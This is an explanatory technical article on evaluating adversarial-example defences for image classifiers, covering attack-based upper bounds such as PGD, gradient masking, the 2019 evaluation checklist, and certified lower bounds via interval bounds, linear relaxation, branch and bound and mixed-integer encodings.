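# Evaluating image-classifier defences: provable bounds, random-noise baselines, and targeted and untargeted attacks

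## What a defence claims and what a test can show

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on ones that someone has tampered with. A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to turn a right label into a wrong one, and researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. A defence is a change to the classifier, or to its training, meant to keep the labels correct under such attacks. Researchers have proposed many defences, but others have broken most of the ones they examined closely, usually because the original tests were too weak to find the adversarial examples.

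### The classifier, the attacker and the budget

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on), is a convenient running example. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. They run from 0 to 255, though most papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier turns these numbers into ten raw scores called logits, one per class, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest of the other nine. The label is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, so an attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

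Testing a defence requires a definition of "slightly altered". The usual one limits the size of the change to the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the change is a list of 3,072 differences, one per pixel value. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest of those differences, ignoring sign. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

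The two norms permit quite different changes to an image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would let an attacker move a single value halfway across its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rules out. But the ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and budget.

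Norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker is normally assumed to have white-box access, which means knowing the network's design, its weights and how the defence works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold only the random numbers that a randomised defence draws during classification. They also keep to the threat model stated in each defence's paper. Allowing larger changes would often make the attack easy, but it would not refute the paper's claims.

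### An unknown number between two known ones

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, and testers can measure it by running the classifier. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change, and there are too many changes to try one at a time. Even if pixel values change only in whole steps, each has up to 17 possible settings (from 8 below to 8 above), so a photograph with 3,072 pixel values has up to 17^3,072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

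Evaluators can bound robust accuracy from above and below, and attacks provide the upper bound. If an allowed change to an image produces a wrong label, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the changed image. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after all the attacks tried. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than this, but it can be much lower, because the attacks may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining images.

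Proofs do it from below. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for a given image, that no allowed change alters the label. The share of images for which it proves the correct label safe is the certified accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot be lower than that, provided the verifier's proofs are right. Here too there is slack, since a verifier can fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact robust. Put together:

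certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test images right, attacks break 350 of those, and a verifier proves 200 safe. Robust accuracy is then between 20% and 50%, because the remaining 300 correctly classified images are undecided. Many papers report only the upper figure and call it "robust accuracy", which causes a lot of confusion. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

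Even the upper bound is valid only if every altered image the attack counts stays within the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version that got this wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so some changes were ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defence, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its finished images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defence and data.

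### How PGD works

Most white-box attacks rely on gradients. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the picture. A typical choice is cross-entropy, which is high when the network assigns the true class a low probability. The gradient of the loss then indicates, for each of the 3,072 pixel values, whether a small nudge up or down would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses this over and over. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes as follows:

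1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid pixel range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps some hundreds of times, and check whether the label is now wrong.

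In symbols, each round replaces the current picture x′ by Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))), where L is the loss, y the true class, α the step size and Π the pulling-back. (The attack climbs the loss, so strictly the "descent" is on its negative.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They also trained networks on the adversarial examples that PGD produces, a defence known as adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-size step, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% under twenty. A reader who saw only the 56.1% figure would have overestimated the defence by at least ten percentage points.

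Testing a defence only with one-step attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tried only the fast gradient sign method and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. That figure cannot be the true robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey.

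It is harder to say whether twenty steps of PGD come close to the true value. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that more restarts would not have helped much, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exclude an isolated, much worse point that gradients rarely lead to. Still, the result has held up well compared with others in the field. Athalye and colleagues tested a batch of defences a year later and broke most of them, but adversarial training kept an accuracy of 47% at essentially the same budget.

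### Gradient masking

PGD relies on the gradient to find adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the local gradient does not point towards them, so PGD fails to find them. The resulting high accuracy under attack is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is too loose to be of much use.

A defence can end up in this state in several ways. Athalye and colleagues describe operations that have no usable derivative, randomness that makes each gradient different from the last, and very deep chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Training can also produce it unintentionally. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied networks trained on one-step adversarial examples from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Such training can reach a low loss either by making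 the network robust or by making its loss surface so sharply curved around each picture that a single gradient step no longer produces an effective attack.

In an ordinary network, the changes from one-step and multi-step attacks had an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.13. After one-step adversarial training, it was 0.02. The gradients grew on average rather than shrinking. The strongest evidence comes from comparing one-step attacks on 10,000 test images. Changes computed on the trained network itself caused errors on 26.6% of the images, while changes computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it, so when the first does worse, misleading gradients are the first explanation to consider.

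The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined feeds a network randomly altered copies of a picture at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several of its layers by an unusual voting rule. Two results seemed to support it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks, at the 8/255 budget. Large changes aimed at a class such as "cat" also produced images that looked like cats, which often goes with real robustness. But plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. Computing the attack on a copy of the network that used a simple average instead of the voting rule, then testing the altered images on the real defence, lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging each gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images, which is too few for a difference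 of two or three points to be meaningful but enough for a drop of fifty.

### The 2019 checklist

By 2018 failures of this kind had become routine. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. The study won a best-paper award at another conference, ICML, and Nicholas Carlini used the second talk that came with the award to give advice on testing defences. He put the advice online in May 2018 as *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. The page now carries a notice that it is out of date and refers readers to the longer paper that grew out of it.

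The longer paper, which Carlini and eight co-authors at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen released in February 2019, contains the checklist. Most published defences had been broken quickly, and the group was less worried that progress was slow than that it was hard to see. They wrote for people who build defences and for reviewers who judge whether a test was thorough.

The checklist has three tiers. The top tier lists common severe flaws, any of which can void a robustness claim altogether, such as a vague threat model or attacks that nobody adapted to the defence at hand. Common pitfalls come next: too few kinds of attack, say, or an attack stopped before it had converged. The last tier, special-case pitfalls, holds seven items that matter for a smaller fraction of evaluations or that add supporting evidence. Three of these seven are the subject here:

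- "Investigate if it is possible to use provable approaches", which means looking into whether the model allows a proved lower bound.
- "Attack with random noise of the correct norm", and check that the noise succeeds less often than white-box attacks do.
- "Use both targeted and untargeted attacks during evaluation", and state which type is in use.

The item on provable approaches concerns the lower bound on robust accuracy. The items on random noise and on targeted and untargeted attacks concern the upper bound and whether the attacks used to obtain it were effective. Their place in the bottom tier should not count too heavily against them. Random noise also appears in the top tier, as one of several attacks to compare with the adapted ones. It is the only one of the three that Carlini had already recommended in 2018.

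"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls its checklist a living document and predicts that other flaws will become the common ones in time. The checklist has changed little since February 2019, and the three items above are unchanged. The version in the public repository adds advice on running attacks from several random starting points and on checking that both the loss and the success rate have stopped changing. The changelog has only two entries, both from the first days.

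The first instruction on the list is not to follow it mindlessly. According to the list, its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. It adds that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item, while some of the strongest defences known at the time, including adversarial training with PGD, did not. Each item was included because following it would have exposed the flaw in several known broken evaluations.

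Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tried attacks adapted to the defence in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one with tools already in the literature, though no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

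## Deciding whether a lower bound can be proved

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) prefer proofs to heuristic tests because a proved lower bound holds against any attack invented later. Their checklist only asks evaluators to decide whether such a proof is possible, which takes much less work than producing one.

The first step is to check the attack results, because if PGD already breaks nearly every image at the stated budget, almost none are left that could be proved robust. Otherwise, the answers to four questions determine which methods can still be used.

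### Can a verifier describe the threat model?

A verifier needs a precisely defined set of allowed changes. An ℓ∞ budget is the easiest case because it gives each pixel value a lower and an upper limit, so the allowed images form a box. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the annual contest in which verifiers work on such problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. For robustness, the condition describes a failure, in which a wrong class gets the highest score. The verifier has to show that no input in the set meets the condition, or return one that does.

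Other norms take more effort. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) handled the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, by rewriting each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) is an operation most networks already contain. This worked with an existing verifier without changes to its code, but it added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels in the images and made the proofs slower.

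An ℓ2 ball of radius ε fits inside the ℓ∞ box with the same ε, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. But the box is far larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the corners of its box lie about 55ε (√3,072 × ε) from the centre, and the proof will often fail on images that are robust within the ball. The usual alternative for ℓ2 budgets is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Its guarantee holds with a stated high probability and applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

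Some changes that no norm captures can still be defined as a formal set. One VNN-COMP benchmark models a camera that shifts or turns slightly. Its designers computed each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, then gave the verifier the resulting box. The winning program solved 99 of the 100 problems, though the movements are only around a hundred-thousandth of a metre. Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of a digit classifier and limits the generator's settings, so that a proof covers every image those settings can produce. The winner solved all 72 problems.

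No method can prove a lower bound for a threat model stated only in words, such as "any change a person would not notice". Someone first has to define a formal set of changes to replace it, and the proof then covers only that set.

### Is the model a fixed function with supported layers?

Verifiers analyse functions that always give the same logits for the same image, so they cannot be applied directly to a defence that draws fresh random numbers at each classification. Fixing the random seed makes the defence deterministic, but the proof then covers only one draw, and the deployed defence will make others.

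If the random numbers stay within known limits, the evaluator can give them to the verifier as extra inputs and try to prove the label correct for every combination of draw and allowed change. One VNN-COMP benchmark treats the four noise values of an image generator this way, and the winner solved 20 of its 21 problems. A defence that draws thousands of numbers per image would be much harder to verify. This standard is also stricter than most such defences claim to meet, since they claim only to be right on most draws. Randomised smoothing remains an option where the randomness is plain added noise. For random cropping, resizing or switching between networks, there is usually no ready method.

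Whether a bound can be proved also depends on the network's layers. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, accepts convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent layers, transformers and many nonlinear functions, but it may still prove little about a network it accepts. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights or activations take only the values +1 and −1. No program proved any image robust across its 45 problems. The winner found counterexamples for 36, so most of the properties were false, and it left the other nine undecided.

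Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are also difficult to verify. The competition's two examples have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the budget is only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 problems. A lower-ranked program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result may be unreliable. The benchmark's designers had removed the images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

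### How large is the network, and did its makers train it for verification?

In 2017 Carlini and colleagues wrote that sound verification was limited to networks with a few hundred nodes. According to the checklist two years later, proof methods still often worked only on networks designed for them, and verifying even a modestly sized network was often computationally intractable.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

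The 94% somewhat overstates how well the winner did on images. Almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and the winner solved all of them. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 160 of 200 problems for CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and 177 of 200 for TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). The designers had filtered out the easiest of these images, but they had also trained the CIFAR-100 networks using bounds from a verification method, which makes proofs easier to find.

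VGG-16, the network with 138 million parameters, classifies full-sized ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 problems, but some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel, so this result is weak evidence that it can prove a bound when the attacker can change every pixel.

What remains, then, depends on size and training together:

- With some tens of thousands of parameters or fewer, a complete verifier, meaning one that decides every case given enough time, is a reasonable choice for many ordinary networks.
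- With up to a few million parameters and training aimed at verification, a program such as α,β-CROWN will decide most images within minutes.
- At the same size without such training, it is still worth running the verifier on a sample of images and at smaller budgets, but the evaluator should expect many timeouts.
- Well beyond that size, the realistic options are randomised smoothing and a proof on a small copy of the defence.

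These boundaries are rough, and a disappointing first run does not show that a lower bound can't be proved. Incomplete verifiers simplify the problem to save time, so they miss some proofs, and they do worse when the network was trained with a different kind of bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes a digit classifier for which one slow verifier certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. Running a fast verifier first, and the slow one only on the images left over, certified 36% in 72 minutes. The network was the same both times, so the lower figure was partly due to the verifier.

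Long time limits often add little. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10. For one training method, this reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same networks still ranked best.

### Does the proof cover the whole defence?

Many defences add something around the network, and a proof about the network alone may not apply to the combination. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels before classification, a change of 8/255 can move the rounded value to the next level, more than 30/255 away. A proof that the network withstands changes of 8/255 does not cover this larger change.

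The cleanest solution is to make the preprocessing part of the network. A blur is a convolution, so it can serve as the first layer. Rounding is harder because its output changes in jumps, though PyRAT, which came third at VNN-COMP, supports rounding down. Alternatively, the evaluator can work out by hand how far each value can move during preprocessing and run the verifier on that larger box. Neither method is practical for a defence that uses an image generator to redraw the picture over hundreds of random steps.

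Adding a detector that can refuse suspicious images changes the property to be proved, because the defence then fails only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector also accepts the image. A proof has to show that no allowed change causes both. This is possible in principle if the detector is a neural network, since the competition's new problem format allows several networks in one property. The evaluator also has to count refusals of unaltered images as errors, because otherwise a detector that refuses everything would receive a perfect certificate. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the detector becomes stricter, but their checklist includes no proof method for such defences.

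No standard method gives a lower bound for the published version of the ensemble defence that Zhang and colleagues broke. Its ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is easy to describe, but the defence classifies randomly altered copies of each picture, so it is not the fixed function that an ordinary verifier requires. Randomised smoothing would require a different classifier, with its own noise and vote. An evaluator could have known all this before running any tests.

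### How much a proof is likely to yield

Even when every answer is favourable, the proved lower bound may be modest. VNN-COMP's "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark is a good guide to what can currently be proved. Its six networks are seven-layer convolutional networks, some of them widened, and all were produced by certified training. This method computes a cautious bound on the worst-case loss for each training image and adjusts the network to reduce that bound. The results below come from α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

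| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

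At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may well be more robust. Its robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the undecided images are robustly classified, while the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. Extra width made the network harder to verify, and we can't distinguish that from a loss of robustness using certified accuracy alone.

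For the competition, the benchmark's designer picked 60 of these images, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and no other program solved more than 33.

The CIFAR-10 networks in the table have much lower clean accuracy than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which labels around 95% of unaltered photographs correctly. The difference is about 10 or 11 percentage points at 2/255 and 37 or 38 at 8/255.

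Kaulen and colleagues studied this trade-off by tuning several training methods for clean and certified accuracy at once. All the methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. At 2/255, one of their networks has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, and another has 79.87% and 64.54%. At 8/255, one has 56.06% clean and 34.26% certified accuracy, and another has 50.98% and 35.35%, so the second gains about one point of certified accuracy but loses about five points of clean accuracy. These results are not upper limits, since the competition networks do slightly better on both measures.

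Progress at the larger budget has nearly stopped. The 35.35% comes from plain IBP, the oldest of the methods, which matches the newest when carefully tuned. Kaulen and colleagues warn that published figures tend to be too high because researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they report on. When they tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse. The proofs for the test images remain valid, but the percentages overstate what to expect on new images.

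A related limit from the 2019 checklist still applies: a proof covers only the specific images that the verifier examined. For new photographs, a certified accuracy of 66% is an estimate, just as clean accuracy is. A guarantee for any particular new photograph requires running the verifier again on that photograph.

Carlini and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that the best heuristic defences often had "orders of magnitude better (estimated) robustness" than the provable ones. They did not say how they measured this. If the measure is accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the gap in 2026 is much smaller than that. Certified accuracy is about 35%, compared with the 47% that adversarial training kept under attack in 2018, though later heuristic defences have scored higher still. The heuristic figures are estimates because they are only upper bounds on robustness. The 2019 claim holds up better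 for larger images, since certified training on TinyImageNet still works with a budget of 1/255.

### Proving the result on a small copy

If size is the only obstacle, the evaluator can apply the same defence to a small network and prove something there. Carlini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017, using a verifier called Reluplex that is both sound (its proofs are always right) and complete. It works as follows:

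1. Train two small networks of the same design, one with the defence and one without.
2. For each test image and each wrong class, run a strong attack. The size of the change it finds is an upper limit on the smallest change that works.
3. Ask the verifier whether any smaller change would do, starting at half that size. A counterexample lowers the upper limit, and a proof raises the lower limit.
4. Keep halving the interval until the limits are close together. Carlini and colleagues stopped at 0.001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
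5. Compare the smallest successful changes for the two networks.

Their networks had about 20,000 weights and 24 neurons per layer, and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. For each network and norm, they ran 90 searches, covering nine wrong classes for each of ten digits. Adversarial training, the defence they examined, enlarged the smallest successful change about fourfold.

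A positive result shows that, on the small network, the defence does more than make current attacks fail. Gradient masking cannot produce such a result, because a complete verifier does not depend on following gradients. The test therefore provides evidence about how the defence works without redesigning the defence, even though it was not designed for proofs.

The numbers and the guarantee do not carry over to the large model. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset would probably fail on a small one too, so success on the small one should raise confidence. This inference is the weakest step in the method. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a defence that turns every pixel fully black or fully white removes most small changes without harming the digit, but it would do very badly on colour photographs. A failure on the small copy is not conclusive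 either, because adversarial training is known to need networks with enough capacity.

A better small copy can be built today than in 2017, because verifiers can now decide most images for certain CIFAR-10 networks with millions of parameters. The copy can therefore use the same photographs as the full model, perhaps at a smaller perturbation budget. But copying only solves the problem of size. If the defence draws random crops or has no formal threat model, a bound will be hard to prove for the copy for the same reason as for the full model.

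### What to write when no bound is attainable

Without a proof, the only lower bound on robust accuracy is zero. Evaluators should say so in their report on the defence, call the measured figure "accuracy under attack", and explain what prevents a proof. For example, they could write, "Accuracy under attack is 52% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. No lower bound above zero is available, because the defence crops each image at random and no verifier covers this step."

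If the evaluator ran a verifier and it failed, the report should give the verifier's name and version, the hardware, the time limit and the number of images. It should count proofs, counterexamples and undecided images separately. An undecided image is not evidence that the defence is weak. A counterexample is an adversarial example, so it also counts as an error in the accuracy under attack.

Partial bounds are worth reporting if their limits are stated clearly. A proof at 8/255 covers every smaller budget in the same norm, but a proof at 2/255 does not extend to 8/255. If there is only time to test a random sample of images, the certified share needs an error margin, which for 200 images is up to about seven percentage points either way. A result from a small copy of the model should appear under its own heading, with the copy's size and dataset, so that readers don't mistake it for a bound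 on the full model.

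## Computing a lower bound

To measure certified accuracy, evaluators check how small the margin can get for each image under any allowed change. Finding that minimum exactly can take a very long time, so most methods compute a provable lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, no allowed change can make the margin negative, and the image counts towards certified accuracy if it is correctly classified. If the bound is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose to rule one out.

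Interval bounds, linear relaxation and exact search differ mainly in how cautious they are. A network small enough to work through by hand shows where the differences come from. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both equal to 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so each input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1
- z2 = x1 − x2
- margin = 0.25 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the unaltered input, z1 and z2 are both 0 and the margin is 0.25, so the label is correct. The task is to prove that the margin stays positive over the whole square of allowed inputs.

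### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation tracks a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, from the pixels to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry in W. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the new bounds. The calculation takes about as much computation as classifying the image twice.

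For the small network it goes like this:

1. Each input has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1.
2. z1 and z2 each have centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so both lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. After the ReLU, both lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is at least 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15.

This proves nothing. The limits in step 2 are exact for each unit on its own, but z1 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.6, and z2 only when x2 is 0.4. Step 4 wrongly assumes that both can reach 0.2 at the same time. Interval bounds don't account for such dependencies between units, so in a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

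Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound at the last layer by combining its weights to subtract the logits first, then bounding the difference directly. The margin formula above already has this form. Suppose one unit raises the logits of "cat" and "dog" by the same amount. It has no effect on the margin between them, but separate intervals for the two logits would use the unit's lowest value for "cat" and its highest for "dog". Even with this change, interval bounds are usually too loose to be useful on an ordinary network. They become tight when training penalises looseness, which is the idea behind certified training.

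### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. Linear layers are easy, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. A ReLU causes trouble only if its input can be either positive or negative, in which case the unit is called unstable. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

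αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval.

The verifier works backwards from the margin to the pixels, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of its bounding lines. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the upper line when the ReLU has a negative coefficient and the lower line when the coefficient is positive. (*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) shows the reverse rule, for an upper bound.) The resulting bound is a linear function of the pixels. Its minimum under an ℓ∞ budget of ε is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

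In the example, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2 for both units, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. Both ReLUs have a minus sign, which gives

margin ≥ 0.25 − (0.5·z1 + 0.1) − (0.5·z2 + 0.1) = 0.05 − 0.5(z1 + z2) = 0.55 − x1.

The second input cancels out, which interval bounds do not capture. Since x1 is at most 0.6, the margin is at least −0.05. This is 0.1 higher than the interval bound, but it is still negative, so it is not a proof. The true margin along the edge where x1 = 0.6 is 0.05, and the bound is lower because the two upper lines together exceed the two ReLUs by exactly 0.1 there.

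The slope α did not affect this bound because the calculation used neither ReLU's lower line, but it can matter a lot in deeper networks. For example, the expression ReLU(z) − 0.5z, with z between −0.2 and 0.2, has a true minimum of 0. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.1, while a slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a verifier can tune thousands of slopes by gradient ascent without risking a false proof. The competition winner α,β-CROWN, whose α refers to these slopes, does this.

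*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that relaxing the units one at a time drops the dependencies between units in the same layer. No choice of slope restores them. The tightest joint relaxation of z1 and z2 would give +0.05 here, without any further work. However, describing more than a few units jointly soon takes too much computation, so verifiers mostly use joint relaxations in small groups or turn to exact search.

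### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the allowed inputs into regions according to the sign of an unstable unit. Within each region, that unit's ReLU is simply z or simply 0, so it needs no approximation. The verifier computes a new bound for each region, discards the regions it has proved, and divides the rest again. For the example:

1. Without any division, the linear relaxation gives −0.05.
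2. Divide on the sign of z1. Where z1 ≤ 0, its ReLU is 0, and the upper line for z2 gives a margin of at least 0.15 − 0.5·z2, which is never below 0.05. This region is finished.
3. Where z1 ≥ 0, the same reasoning gives 0.15 − z1 − 0.5·z2, which falls to −0.05 when both inputs are 0.6. This region needs another division, on the sign of z2.
4. Where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the margin is exactly 0.25 − z1, so it is at least 0.05.
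5. Where both are positive, the margin is exactly 0.25 − z1 − z2 = 1.25 − 2·x1, which is again at least 0.05.

The margin is therefore at least 0.05 everywhere, so the image is robust. No better bound is possible, because the margin is exactly 0.05 at the input (0.6, 0.5).

Two unstable units have four combinations of signs, but the search needed only three regions. Savings like this make the method practical, because k unstable units allow up to 2^k combinations, which is more than a billion for only 30 units. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), cites a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast on every network.

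The search can also end early if it finds a counterexample. When a region's bound is negative, the verifier runs the real network at the point where the bound is lowest. A negative bound alone must not be reported as a successful attack, because the real margin may still be positive. In step 1 above, that point could be (0.6, 0.5), where the relaxed margin is −0.05 but the real margin is 0.05, so it is not an adversarial example and the search continues.

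α,β-CROWN follows this scheme on graphics processors. According to Ladner and colleagues, it builds the sign conditions into its linear bounds (this is the β in the name), which lets it process many regions quickly. It also adds cutting planes, meaning extra linear conditions that rule out impossible combinations of units. For smaller networks it can use mixed-integer programming as well.

### The mixed-integer encoding

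A mixed-integer program asks for the minimum of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such problems have existed for decades. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable unit y = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, by adding a switch a:

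- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. When a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. Together, the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The binary variable a is not needed for stable units.

For the example, the solver minimises 0.25 − y1 − y2, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and one set of constraints for each unit (l = −0.2, u = 0.2). The answer is 0.05, as before. If the switches may also take values between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes a linear relaxation, as Tjeng and colleagues note. The solver could then choose the input (0.6, 0.5) with both switches at 0.75 and both units at 0.15, which gives −0.05 again, although each ReLU's true output there is only 0.1. Solvers typically start from this relaxed problem and then force the switches to 0 or 1 one after another, which is in effect the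 same search as branch and bound.

How long this takes depends heavily on the limits l and u. On one MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the limits over all valid pixel values instead of only those within the budget, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the number of search steps rose from about 2 to 650. Good limits show that most units are stable, and each stable unit removes a switch. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute fast interval limits first, and use slower linear programming only for units whose sign the intervals don't determine.

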